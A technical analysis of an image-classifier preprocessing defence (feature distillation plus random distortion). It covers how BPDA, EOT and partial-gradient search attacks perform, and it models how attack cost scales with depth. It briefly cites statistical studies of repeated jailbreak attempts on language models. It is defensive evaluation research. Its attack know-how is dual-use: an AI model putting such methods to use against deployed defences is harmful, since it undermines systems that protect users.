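Those BPDA attacks replaced the entire preprocessing function, including the distortion, with the identity. An attacker could try a closer approximation, so Qiu and colleagues trained a six-layer auto-encoder, a network that takes in an image and produces another, to reproduce the output of compression and distortion together. An attack using the auto-encoder's derivative succeeded on none of 100 images within the limit.

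They attribute this to the auto-encoder's poor imitation of the defence. The auto-encoder's output differed from the defence's by 0.16 on average, and the two scored 0.36 on a measure of structural similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. But 0.16 may be about as close as any such network could get. The auto-encoder always gives the same output for the same image, while the defence gives a different one each time, so the auto-encoder minimises squared error by producing the average of the defence's outputs. If two random outputs of the defence typically differ by 0.22, each differs from that average by about 0.22/√2, or 0.16.

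More training would therefore have helped little. The test shows that one fixed network is a bad substitute for a stage that moves pixels at random, as Sitawarin and colleagues later found with BaRT. It is much weaker evidence about how robust the defence is. The auto-encoder attack was weaker than even the crude identity, which had reached 2%, or 7% with averaging, and an evaluator would normally take such a result as a sign of a bad gradient.

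### The case the designers make

Qiu and colleagues argue that earlier preprocessing defences each lacked at least one of the required properties, and that attackers exploited whichever was missing. In the journal version, they compare their method with 11 published defences, which keep between 0% and 13% accuracy under attack, while theirs keeps 58%. Some of these figures come from other papers, and the perturbation limits vary. The comparison lists FD at 10%, the figure Liu and colleagues published, but Qiu and colleagues' own BPDA run in the same paper left FD with around 40%.

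They claim the usual advantages of preprocessing over adversarial training, and also a practical advantage over BaRT. BaRT requires implementing 25 transformations and selects 5 to 10 of them for every image. Two fixed steps are much easier to run on a small device with limited computing power.

The journal abstract says that the method can effectively mitigate all existing standard and advanced attacks. FenceBox presents the combination more cautiously, as an illustration that weaker stages can add up to a stronger defence and that designers should start from how the attacks work. It does not present FD+RDG, or the version with three FD passes, as "the ultimate solution". The journal version also predicts that more sophisticated attacks will defeat the method in the near future. Such an attack might approximate only part of the preprocessing function. The 2020 papers had already tested a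 similar attack, a partial-gradient search that follows the gradient through RDG and handles FD by trial and error.

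## Searching with a partial gradient and counting the rounds

Since only FD blocks the gradient in FD+RDG, an attacker can optimise the image as if FD were absent and check afterwards whether the result gets past it. Qiu and colleagues call this partial-gradient search a semi-brute-force attack. For one image and one target label, it goes as follows:

1. Leave FD out and treat the system as f(RDG(x)), the classifier behind the distortion alone.
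2. Draw 30 random versions of RDG, compute the gradient of the loss for the target label through each, and average the results, as in EOT.
3. Move the image a step in the direction that makes the target label more likely. This gives a new candidate.
4. Run the candidate through the whole pipeline: FD, a fresh draw of RDG, and the classifier.
5. Stop if the classifier gives the target label and the perturbation is within the limit. Otherwise, return to step 2.

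The averaged gradient is the same as in EOT with the identity substituted for FD alone, except that the attacker evaluates everything at x instead of FD(x). FD affects the search only through the yes-or-no answer in step 4, and the attacker can't tell from a "no" where to move next. A white-box attacker runs these tests on a private copy of the system, so failed candidates take computing time but never reach the real system.

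In FenceBox, Qiu and colleagues report that after 50 rounds the search had produced the target label for 40% of the images behind FD+RDG, compared with 6% for BPDA and EOT together. The search ignores FD, so it should not do so much better than an attack that takes FD into account. It probably did because their BPDA attack replaced the distortion, as well as FD, with the identity when calculating gradients, while the search used the distortion's true derivative. The low success rate of BPDA and EOT is therefore a poor measure of FD+RDG's robustness.

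### Why some candidates get past FD

Many candidates survive compression even though the search doesn't optimise for it. As with rounded pixels, FD preserves a small change on average if the coefficients are spread evenly. When the attacker adds 5 to a coefficient with a step of 30, the output rises by 30 one time in six and otherwise stays the same, for an average increase of 5.

The output change varies widely around that average from one coefficient to another, with a standard deviation of √(5 × 25), or about 11, which is more than twice the change itself. An image has more than a quarter of a million coefficients, so much of this noise cancels out, but what remains can push the image towards the target label or away from it. Real photographs favour the defender more than this calculation suggests, because most of their coefficients for fine detail lie close to zero, in the middle of a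 rounding interval, where rounding removes a change of 5.

Larger perturbations are harder to remove, and FD can distort but not erase one at the ℓ2 limit. The cosine transform preserves root-mean-square size, so if such a perturbation covers all frequencies evenly, it changes the coefficients by about 13 brightness levels, the same as the pixels. Even a coefficient that starts at exactly zero switches to another multiple of the step once it changes by more than half a step, which is 10 or 15. If the changes are normally distributed, 43% of such coefficients switch when the step is 20, and 24% when it is 30.

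Each round moves the image slightly, so a different set of coefficients crosses a switching point. The test also draws new random numbers for the distortion. Two successive candidates that score nearly the same without FD can therefore get different labels from the full pipeline. EOT helps too, because it favours images that keep the target label under many random distortions. Such an image may have enough margin to succeed even after rounding removes some of its perturbation.

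### Rounds needed at each depth

Qiu and colleagues then put a second and a third copy of FD in front of RDG and counted how many rounds the search needed to reach each of five success rates.

| Defence | 10% ASR | 30% ASR | 50% ASR | 70% ASR | 90% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD+RDG | 14 | 38 | 59 | 207 | 7,424 |
| FD×2+RDG | 31 | 83 | 538 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| FD×3+RDG | 57 | 216 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

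A second FD multiplies the number of rounds by about 2.2 in both the 10% and 30% columns, by 9 at 50%, and by more than 48 at 70%. A third FD multiplies it again by 1.8 at 10%, by 2.6 at 30%, and by more than 18 at 50%. Extra copies thus make the easiest images moderately harder to attack and the more resistant ones much harder. The 90% column adds little, because 7,424 is so close to the 10,000-round cut-off that we can only tell the factor is at least 1.3.

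Within a row, most of the rounds go to a minority of images. Against FD+RDG, the search reached 70% after 207 rounds and needed another 7,217 for the next 20 images. Against FD×2+RDG, it reached 50% after 538 rounds, and the remaining 9,462 rounds added fewer than 20 images.

The relevant column depends on the attacker's goal. The 10% column is closest to the case of an attacker who needs any one of many images to get through, and there going from one FD to three raises the number of rounds from 14 to 57. An attacker who must change the label of one particular photograph may need thousands of rounds if that photograph is resistant. Three depths are too few to distinguish steady doubling from slower growth without a probability model of how the images differ.

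The second FD looks less effective when measured by correct labels. In FenceBox, adding it cut the targeted attack's success rate after 50 rounds from 40% to 17%, but raised the share of attacked images that kept their correct label only from 40% to 55%. The share that got some other wrong label rose from 20% to 28%, so the classifier was still wrong on 45% of the images, down from 60%. The extra stage would therefore have hindered an attacker content with any wrong label much less than one who needed a specific label, even though the attack was not designed for the easier aim.

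### What a round costs

According to Qiu and colleagues, 10,000 rounds took 19 hours and 54 minutes on four GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cards, a consumer graphics card from 2017. That is about 7.2 seconds a round. The total comes to about 80 GPU-hours for the 100 images, or 48 minutes on one card for each image. At a constant 7.2 seconds a round, the counts correspond to these running times on the same four cards:

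| Defence | 10% ASR | 30% ASR | 50% ASR | 70% ASR | 90% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD+RDG | 1.7 min | 4.5 min | 7 min | 25 min | 14.8 h |
| FD×2+RDG | 3.7 min | 10 min | 64 min | over 19.9 h | over 19.9 h |
| FD×3+RDG | 6.8 min | 26 min | over 19.9 h | over 19.9 h | over 19.9 h |

These times are approximate. The search drops each image once the attack on it succeeds, so the early rounds, which still included all 100 images, probably took longer than average. Depth should have little effect on the time per round, because FD runs only in the test and the gradient calculation skips it.

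It is less clear what a round contains. The timing makes it very unlikely that each round is a complete attack, although FenceBox could be read that way, since it describes the attacker as trying different adversarial examples until one gets through. One averaged step for 100 images takes 100 × 30 = 3,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. Four cards working for 7.2 seconds provide about 29 GPU-seconds, so each card would have to manage about 105 passes a second. For Inception V3, that is roughly 2.4 trillion arithmetic operations a second, a realistic speed at about a fifth of the card's theoretical maximum.

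A complete attack of 50 steps would need 50 times as much, or about 11 times the card's theoretical maximum. Even with only 10 images left to attack, it would need slightly more than that maximum. The wording elsewhere also fits a round being a single step. FenceBox refers to "each round of gradient calculation", and the journal version reports that BPDA's perturbation took 231 rounds to grow to the limit. A round is therefore probably one averaged gradient step followed by one test, though Qiu and colleagues do not state this.

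If so, each of the 10,000 candidates is a small modification of the one before, so they are not independent attempts. If BPDA reached the perturbation limit in 231 steps, a search that lasted 7,424 rounds must have taken smaller steps, pulled the image back within the limit after each step, or started again from the original photograph. If it pulled the image back, most of the rounds went into rearranging a perturbation that had already reached full size.

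Qiu and colleagues consider the attack very computationally demanding and not very practical. Its 10,000 rounds use 300,000 gradients per image (steps times samples), ten times the 30,000 used in the EOT attacks on the defences of Guo and Xie. With an ordinary 30,000 gradients, the attack can run for 1,000 rounds, which is enough to succeed on more than 70% of the images behind FD+RDG and half of those behind FD×2+RDG. The attack is therefore very demanding only for the resistant images. These figures don't show whether a better-guided attack would need as many rounds.

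### Limits of the experiment

With 100 images, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. This error shifts the count by only a few rounds when success rises quickly, but can shift it by thousands when success rises slowly. Against FD+RDG, the search went from 40% to 50% between rounds 50 and 59. Against FD×2+RDG, it reached 50% at round 538 and was still below 70% at round 10,000, so it could have reached 60% almost anywhere in between, if at all.

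Each entry also depends heavily on one image, because the search reaches 90% in the round when the attack succeeds on the 90th image. A slightly different sample could have produced a figure very different from 7,424. The search is also random, and the table gives only one count for each combination, with no range over repeated runs. If all three defences were tested on the same 100 images, as they probably were, comparisons between rows are more reliable than the individual entries.

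Because of the cut-off, "over 10,000" includes both images that need 10,001 rounds and images that no allowed perturbation can push to the target label. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a stronger non-differentiable stage could stop the attack completely. The table is compatible with that for some images, but equally compatible with a search that was too short or too poorly guided.

The attack may also look stronger than it is, because the full pipeline is random and the search stops the first time a candidate gets the target label. Suppose each candidate works on only one random draw in 1,000. A search of 10,000 rounds would almost certainly record a success, but the winning image would still fail 999 times out of 1,000 when submitted again. FenceBox describes no retest on fresh draws. This matters most for the longest searches, which have the most chances to succeed by luck. A careful evaluator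 would run each winning image through the pipeline many times and report how often it works.

The experiment covers one classifier, one dataset and one random stage. Its deeper stacks only add copies of FD, so the table gives no direct evidence about stacks of different stages. The May paper reports accuracy on ordinary images for FD+RDG (95%) but not for the versions with two or three copies of FD, so a reader cannot tell how much the extra copies reduce it. *Beware the Black-Box*, which used a two-pass form of FD because it defended better, found no ideal balance between defence and ordinary accuracy on some of its datasets.

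Later versions of the work do not settle these questions. The counts in FenceBox are identical to those in the May paper. A fresh run of a random search would be unlikely to produce the same counts, so they are a reprint rather than a replication. *An Effective and Efficient Preprocessing-based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, an anonymised draft by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, leaves out both the search and the table, as does the journal version. Both instead report that the attack success rate stays under 7% over 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT, whereas the search had reached 10% against FD+RDG in 14 rounds. The later defence has a different quantisation table, so the search might do worse against it, but neither version tests this.

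### Why should repeating FD help?

The difference between the table's first two rows is surprising. A second identical pass cuts the image into the same blocks, where the coefficients are already multiples of their quantisation steps, so it leaves them unchanged. In exact arithmetic, FD(FD(x)) = FD(x), so FD×2+RDG and FD×3+RDG should be no harder to attack than FD+RDG.

Qiu and colleagues present the extra copy as following an idea from the original FD paper, but Liu and colleagues place their two passes differently. The first pass takes place in the camera or other sensor, before the attacker touches the image, and the second takes place afterwards. Suppose a coefficient starts at 74, the step is 30 and the attacker adds 2. The order of the operations decides the result:

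| Order of operations | Value after each operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no attack | 74 → 60 | 60 |
| Attack, then one pass | 74 → 76 → 90 | 90 |
| Pass, attack, pass (Liu's two-pass mode) | 74 → 60 → 62 → 60 | 60 |
| Attack, pass, pass (FD×2) | 74 → 76 → 90 → 90 | 90 |

In Liu's two-pass mode, the early pass rounds the coefficient to a multiple of the step, so the later pass removes the attacker's small change. In FD×2, both passes come after the attack. The first turns a change of 2 into a difference of 30 from the unattacked output, and the second preserves that difference. Liu's argument for two passes therefore does not apply to FD×2. The argument also depends on a trusted camera, but a defender does not have one when the attacker supplies the image.

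The measured gain is unlikely to be due to chance. After 50 rounds, the success rates were 40% with one FD and 17% with two. This 23-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about 6 points, and the third copy continues the trend. Something in the real implementation must have made the second pass do more than it does in theory.

Rounding pixels to whole numbers between the passes shifts each pixel by at most 0.5, which moves a coefficient by at most 8 × 0.5 = 4. FD's smallest half-step is 10, so the second pass returns every coefficient to its earlier value. An ordinary JPEG pass with a different quantisation table would not help either if it used the same blocks. For each coefficient, the quantiser with the smaller step moves the value by less than half the larger step, so repeating the two passes gives the same result as applying them once.

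Several other details could matter:

- Coarse rounding can push pixels below 0 or above 255. Cutting them back to the allowed range changes the coefficients again, sometimes by more than half a step.
- Many JPEG programs store colour at reduced resolution, and repeated shrinking and enlarging can blur it further.
- If the code resizes or shifts the image between passes, the second pass uses different blocks and rounds a new set of coefficients. The images are 299 pixels wide, which is not a multiple of 8, so the code has to do something at the edges.

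The first of these mainly affects very dark or very bright areas, and padding alone affects only the edges. Neither looks large enough to more than halve the success rate. Misaligned blocks could plausibly do so, because they would make the second pass a different operation. The extra "copies" may also have used coarser rounding, like the variants that Liu and colleagues call FD(2x) and FD(3x), which did keep more correct labels under BPDA. However, FenceBox describes stacking one extra FD operation, which supports the reading that the same operation was repeated.

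The missing accuracy on ordinary images would help show how much the second pass changes an image. If it changes the image very little, accuracy should stay near 95%, but the gain in resistance is then hard to explain. A substantial change would make the gain easier to explain, but accuracy may have dropped. Comparing FD(x) with FD(FD(x)) pixel by pixel on a few photographs would be a more direct check and would take minutes.

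## Modelling how cost grows with success rate and depth

Qiu and colleagues published round counts but did not fit a model to them. The counts stop at 10,000 rounds and three copies of FD, so anything beyond that, such as the cost of breaking the last few images or a deeper stack, has to be estimated with a model. All the fits and predictions below are new calculations from those counts. They start from the simplest assumption and add to it where it doesn't match the data.

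### One chance for every image

Suppose each round has the same chance p of producing the target label, for every image and regardless of earlier rounds. An image then survives k rounds with probability (1 − p)^k, so

ASR(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Under this model, halving the number of images the search has not yet broken always takes the same number of rounds. Against FD+RDG, the search broke half the images in 59 rounds, which gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/59), or about 0.012. At that rate, it should break 90% of them by about round 196. It actually took 7,424 rounds, 38 times as many.

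A different p does not help. The value that gives 90% at round 7,424 puts the halfway point at round 2,235 instead of 59. The reason becomes clear if we calculate p separately for each stretch of the search, counting only the images still unbroken at the start of that stretch:

| Success rate | Rounds | Chance per round for each unbroken image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 1–14 | 0.75% |
| 10 to 30% | 15–38 | 1.0% |
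| 30 to 50% | 39–59 | 1.6% |
| 50 to 70% | 60–207 | 0.34% |
| 70 to 90% | 208–7,424 | 0.015% |

The chance roughly doubles over the first 59 rounds and then falls about a hundredfold. The obvious explanation for the fall is that some images are harder to attack than others.

### Images that differ in difficulty

If each image has its own p, fixed throughout the search, the easy images break first. The remaining images are increasingly the hard ones, so the average chance of success per round falls.

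How fast the unbroken share falls depends on how many images have a very small p. After k rounds, the search has broken most images with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of images with p below 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is about 1/k (the exact average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1)), and halving it takes about twice as many rounds. If more images have p near zero, each halving takes more than twice the rounds.

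The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a spread. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and when α is below 1 it piles up near zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it to model repeated attempts to make a language model answer harmful requests, and derives a formula for a large number of attempts. In the notation used here:

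1 − ASR(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The bracketed term is constant, so the unbroken share falls as a power of k, and only α determines how fast.

Other distributions give the same kind of tail. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that a power law with exponent b appears when, and under mild conditions only when, the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). They wanted to explain why repeated attempts by language models follow a power law on average even though each single problem follows the constant-chance formula. Their data covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and a small number of very hard items accounted for the power law. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. Attackers got it to comply with every harmful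 request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard items to produce the tail.

For FD+RDG, the unbroken share fell from 30% to 10% while the rounds grew from 207 to 7,424. The exponent over that stretch is

α = ln(0.3/0.1) / ln(7,424/207) ≈ 0.31

With an exponent of 0.31, halving the share of unbroken images multiplies the number of rounds by 2^(1/0.31), or roughly ten. This estimate comes from only 30 images, 20 of which the attack broke. Allowing for sampling error, the exponent could plausibly lie between 0.17 and 0.45, so halving the share could take anywhere from 5 to 60 times as many rounds.

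A full beta distribution that matches the counts at 50% and 90% has α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 9.3. The mean chance of success per round is then 3.5%, but about a tenth of images have a chance below 0.01%.

### Three accounts of the last ten images

A much cruder model, with only two groups of images, fits the upper half of the curve equally well. The attack has a 2.1% chance of success per round on 70% of the images and a 0.015% chance on the other 30%. The next table compares the models. The one-chance model is fitted to the measured count at 50%, the beta model to the counts at 50% and 90%, and the two-group model to those at 50%, 70% and 90%, so only the other entries test the models.

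| Rounds against FD+RDG | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 14 | 38 | 59 | 207 | 7,424 | no figure |
| One chance for every image | 9 | 30 | 59 | 102 | 196 | 255 |
| Beta-distributed chances | 3 | 16 | 59 | 293 | 7,424 | 56,000 |
| Two kinds of image | 7 | 26 | 59 | 207 | 7,424 | 12,000 |

The beta model predicts 70% success after 293 rounds, which is close enough to the measured result. At round 207, it predicts a success rate of 66%, within sampling error of the 70% measured at that round.

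The two mixed models diverge at higher success rates. To reach 95%, the two-group model needs about 12,000 rounds, or one day on the four graphics cards that Qiu and colleagues used, while the beta model needs 56,000, or nearly five days. At 99% the gap is far wider, with 23,000 rounds against about 6 million. If more than 5% of the images have no allowed perturbation that produces their target label, the search will never reach 95%.

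The disagreement is about the hardest images. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model that depends on the same point, namely how close the chance of a safe output can come to 1. If it can come arbitrarily close, some cases will always hold out longer, and a power law is possible. If it stays below some limit below 1, each attempt has at least a minimum chance of breaking even the hardest case, and the unbroken share eventually shrinks at least as fast as it would under a constant chance. The published counts contain only one figure beyond 70%, which is not enough to show which kind of tail FD+RDG has.

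### Rounds that depend on one another

Both mixed models overestimate the attack's success in the first few rounds. At round 14, the beta model predicts that the search has broken more than a quarter of the images, but the measured figure is 10%. No other spread of fixed chances would fully correct this. Easy images are broken first, so the average chance per round among the rest can only fall in such a model, whereas the measured average rises from 0.75% to 1.6%.

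The rise is probably due to the perturbation building up. If a round is one gradient step, the first candidates hardly differ from the original photograph, and later ones are more likely to survive compression. The evidence is modest because there are so few images, and the rise is just under two standard errors. The counts for FD×2+RDG show a smaller rise, from 0.34% to 0.48%, and those for FD×3+RDG show none.

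Dependence between rounds could also explain part of the long tail. Once a perturbation reaches full size, each candidate may differ little from the last, and the search can get stuck near a version of the image that doesn't work. An image may therefore withstand thousands of rounds because the search was unlucky, even if it is no harder to attack than the rest.

Restarting the search would distinguish the two explanations. The search broke 70% of images in 207 rounds. If it missed the other 30% by chance, a second run of 207 rounds from a new starting point should break 70% of those, bringing the total to 91% after 414 rounds instead of 7,424. If those images are intrinsically hard, the second run should break very few. Both explanations could easily be partly right, and the published counts do not separate them.

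### How the costs of stages combine

Depth raises a different question: what does an extra stage do to the chance that a candidate succeeds? Let q be the chance that a candidate gets through one stage with its effect intact. There are three simple cases, here with q = 0.1 and three stages:

| What the attacker faces | Expected tries | With q = 0.1, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage independently stops most candidates | 1/qⁿ | 1,000 |
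| The attacker solves one stage at a time and keeps the progress | n/q | 30 |
| The same candidates get through every stage | 1/q | 10 |

A combination lock shows the difference between the first two. Three dials with ten digits each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set one dial at a time. The tries for each dial then add instead of multiplying, so the thief needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

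For an image defence, the cost is additive only if the attacker gets a signal from each stage and can adapt the image to a later stage without undoing the work on an earlier one. A white-box attacker can get the signal by inspecting the image as it leaves each stage. The partial-gradient search that Qiu and colleagues ran uses neither condition, because it tests only the final label.

The third case applies when stages remove the same things, as identical copies of FD should in exact arithmetic. Most real stacks probably lie somewhere between the first case and the third. Let c be the chance that a candidate which has passed the earlier stages also passes the next one. The expected number of tries is then

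1 / (q · c^(n−1))

If c equals q, the stages are independent, and if c is 1, extra stages don't increase the number of tries. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.5, three stages take 40 tries. The number of tries still grows exponentially with depth, but each extra stage only doubles it, whereas an independent stage would multiply it by ten. Testing one stage alone therefore isn't enough to tell a defender the benefit of stacking, because it measures q and the benefit depends on c.

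Liu and colleagues measured a large gain from two passes of FD, but it does not give a value for c because the first pass ran before the attack. Against attackers unaware of the defence, average accuracy on attacked images rose from 56% with one pass to 91% with two. There was no gain against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, where accuracy was 61% with one pass and 58% with two.

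### What the round counts imply about depth

The measured counts for repeated FD rule out two of the simple cases. If extra copies required no more rounds, the counts would stay the same, but the differences are too large for that. If the rounds were additive, FD×2+RDG would need 118 rounds to reach 50% success, double the 59 that FD+RDG needed. Interpolating between the published counts gives a success rate of about 34% by round 118, which is more than two standard errors below 50%.

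A single value of c for every image also fails, because it would multiply the rounds in every column by the same factor. The second copy multiplied the rounds by 2.2 at a success rate of 10% (c ≈ 0.45) and by 9 at 50% (c ≈ 0.11). Images seem to differ in c as well as in p.

Such differences compound with each extra copy. If half of an image's candidates pass each extra copy, adding two copies means the attack must try 4 times as many candidates, compared with 400 times as many if only one in twenty pass. The measured factors from one copy to three are similar, at about 4 for a success rate of 10% and more than 169 for 50%.

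By the same reasoning, the tail exponent should be divided by the number of copies. Suppose a candidate for a given image passes one copy with chance q and n copies with chance qⁿ, and the share of images with q below some small x is proportional to x^a. Because qⁿ is below x exactly when q is below x^(1/n), the share of images with qⁿ below x is proportional to x^(a/n). The exponent is 0.31 for one copy, so it should be about 0.15 for two and 0.10 for three. Halving the unbroken share should then take roughly 10 times as many rounds with one copy, 90 times with two and 900 times with three.

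The counts are roughly compatible with this. For FD×2+RDG, the exponent between 50% and 70% is below 0.17, since the search needed more than 10,000 rounds to reach 70%. For FD×3+RDG, the exponent between 30% and 50% is below 0.09, slightly less than predicted. This is weak support, because the comparison uses a different part of the curve for each depth, and images that the search could never break would also give low exponents. The model also treats copies of FD as separate obstacles, and nobody has explained why identical copies should behave that way.

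### Exponential or polynomial growth

A defender most needs to know whether the attacker's effort grows exponentially with depth n, as it would against n identical, independent obstacles, or only as a power of n. The two are easiest to compare in the 10% column because it has no cut-off entries. Each curve below is a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the three counts.

| Copies of FD | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
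|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rounds for 10% ASR | 14 | 31 | 57 | no figure | no figure |
| Exponential, 7.2 × 2.02ⁿ | 14 | 29 | 59 | 480 | 8,000 |
| Power, 13.7 × n^1.26 | 14 | 33 | 55 | 130 | 250 |

Both curves pass within four rounds of every measurement. Sampling error alone could shift the three counts by about 4, 8 and 20 rounds, so the fit doesn't show which curve is better. Even a model that adds 15 rounds per copy would fit this column, though it fails at 50%. By ten copies, however, the exponential curve predicts 32 times as many rounds as the other curve.

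If the exponential curve is right, each copy of FD doubles the attacker's work at this success rate. If the power curve is right, doubling the number of copies multiplies the work by about 2.4, and each further copy increases the work by a smaller percentage than the one before.

An exponential curve fits the 30% column slightly better than a power curve. The measured counts are 38, 83 and 216 rounds. The exponential curve gives 37, 88 and 210, and the power curve gives 35, 102 and 190. Both curves are again within sampling error.

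At a 50% success rate, the counts are 59, 538 and over 10,000 rounds for one, two and three copies. Extending the first two counts exponentially gives about 4,900 rounds for three copies, and extending them as a power of n gives about 2,000. Both are too low, so cost may grow faster than exponentially, but the figure of 538 is very uncertain. If its true value were above about 770, the third count would be compatible with exponential growth, and if it were above about 1,500, the third count would also be compatible with a power of n.

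### Measurements that would settle it

The quickest useful experiment would test more depths at a low success rate. With six copies, the two curves for a 10% success rate predict 480 and 130 rounds. Running 500 rounds takes about an hour on the original hardware, so an evaluator could test four, five and six copies in an afternoon. A run with RDG alone would provide the missing starting point, the number of rounds needed without FD.

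An evaluator could also measure c directly by taking each candidate that gets the target label through one copy of FD and testing whether it still does so through two and three copies, with the same random draw of RDG each time. This takes little extra compute because it adds only a few forward passes and no gradient computations. If nearly all candidates that pass one copy also pass the next, the copies are not independent obstacles and the published gain must have another source.

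Success rates at five levels also omit most of what the experiment recorded. Publishing the round in which the attack succeeded on each image, and marking the images on which it never did, would show the whole curve. Repeating the search several times for each image would show which images are consistently hard and which only looked hard by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a method that can use such data. The usual method fits a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes and takes its slope. Theirs estimates each item's chance of success in a single attempt, fits a distribution to those chances, and calculates the tail from it. It includes items that never succeed in n attempts by counting them as having a chance between 0 and 1/n. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold, equivalent to using 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

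Their method needs independent attempts, but successive rounds of partial-gradient search are not independent. Each attempt would have to be a whole run of fixed length, say 200 rounds, from a new starting point. The method also cannot rule out that some images are impossible to attack, since these look the same as images whose chance of success is too small to measure.

### What query-complexity theory adds

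A proven minimum number of queries for a successful attack would make curve fitting unnecessary. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) prove such minimums for an attacker who can only query the classifier for labels. They define query complexity as the smallest number of yes-or-no queries an attacker needs to cause, with 99% probability, at least half the error that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data.

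The central argument is a matter of counting. After q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q possible sets of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different attack plans. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

If every plan works against at most one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 questions. The bound grows slowly because each answer can halve the possibilities. A real attack may need many more questions.

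The lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs is much higher for some classifiers than for others. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, Głuch and Urbanke construct a task in which the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. On the same task, they expect an attacker to locate a straight-line boundary with two binary searches, regardless of the number of training examples. The bound is higher when the decision boundary has detail that the attacker cannot predict.

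They also describe an add-on defence for any two-class classifier. The defence uses random smoothing and a random division of the input space. Its bound is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the size of the perturbation, where d is the number of values in the input. For the images in the FD experiments, √d is about 518, so the bound is large only when the perturbation is hundreds of times smaller than the distance between the classes.

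None of this gives a minimum number of rounds for partial-gradient search. Głuch and Urbanke point out that if the attacker knows the training data and training involves no randomness, the query complexity is zero, because the attacker can reconstruct the classifier and study it privately. A white-box attacker already has the classifier. Extra copies of FD hide nothing from this attacker, since their tables are public and they use no random numbers. RDG draws new random numbers for every image, but the theorem concerns randomness that is fixed once, during training. A minimum number of rounds for a white-box attack would have to come from limits on the attacker's computation, and the theorem assumes an attacker with unlimited computation.

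## Checking whether blind search was necessary

The round counts depend on the attack as well as the defence. Partial-gradient search uses no information about FD except whether each candidate got past it, so a better-guided attack might need far fewer rounds. If so, the counts would be due more to the weak search than to the defence.

One comparison makes this likely. Against FD+RDG, the search ignored FD and reached a 90% success rate, while BPDA and EOT together took FD into account and reached about 7%. Part of the gap comes from the length of the attacks, because the BPDA runs stopped when the perturbation reached the limit, while the search went on for 7,424 rounds. But after 50 rounds of each, the search had reached 40% and BPDA with EOT had reached 6%. An attack designed for a defence should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores it, and Tramèr and colleagues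 treat it as a red flag that the two did about equally well in an evaluation they reviewed. The FD+RDG result is much more extreme, because the attack that took FD into account did much worse than the one that ignored it.

### What the identity replaced

The BPDA equations in FenceBox replace the derivative of the whole preprocessing function with the identity. For FD+RDG, that derivative is the product of two matrices, one for the compression and one for the distortion. Only the compression matrix is unusable, but the approximation drops both, so the attacker loses information about where RDG moved each pixel.

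Averaging over random draws does not restore it. In the middle of a 299-pixel image, the journal version's settings shift a pixel by a random distance with a standard deviation of about 4.7 pixels. If the gradient pattern moves with the picture, averaging identity gradients over these shifts blurs it. A pattern that repeats every 40 pixels keeps about 76% of its strength, one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 18%, and one that repeats every 8 keeps 0.1%. The attack can then use only coarse patterns, which may be why averaging raised its success rate only from 2% to about 7%.

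Other results in FenceBox also suggest that BPDA with the identity fails when a stage moves pixels. Its success rate was between 29% and 91% against the library's five noise stages, which are random but leave pixels roughly in place. It never exceeded 4% against the five stages that shift, stretch or crop the picture. In the journal version, Qiu and colleagues also put FD in front of the random resizing stage of Xie and colleagues. BPDA reached only 3% after 50 rounds, although EOT completely defeats the resizing stage when that stage is used alone. A low success rate under this form of BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a stack containing a pixel-moving stage is robust.

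However, it is not certain from the equations what the code did. The same journal paper reports that "BPDA+EOT" reached 100% against random resizing alone, which also moves pixels. The attack probably used the resizing stage's true derivative, but Qiu and colleagues do not say so. If the attack on FD+RDG also used the distortion's true derivative, it followed almost the same gradient as the search, and the gap between 6% and 40% must have another cause, such as the step size or a programming error. Running BPDA and EOT together against RDG alone would have helped distinguish these explanations, but FenceBox does not report such a test. The team released a toolkit with its attacks, and the gradient code in it would be the most direct evidence.

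BPDA's results also differ between the team's papers. In FenceBox, BPDA defeated SHIELD, a defence that compresses each block of the image at a random JPEG quality, on 63% of images after 50 rounds. In the journal version, it succeeded on more than 90%. Both experiments used Inception V3 and 100 ImageNet images.

### Approximating FD alone

The natural fix is to run the real FD, draw 30 versions of RDG, differentiate each one exactly, and use a stand-in only for FD's gradient. None of the four versions of the work reports such an attack, though the journal version suggests approximating part of the preprocessing in future attacks. It is unclear whether anyone has since tried this attack on FD+RDG or FD×3+RDG, so its strength against them can only be predicted.

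| Derivative used for FD | Derivative used for RDG | Success rate against FD+RDG |
|---|---|---|
| identity | identity | 2% at the limit |
| identity | identity, averaged over 30 draws (as the equations imply) | 6% after 50 rounds, about 7% at the limit |
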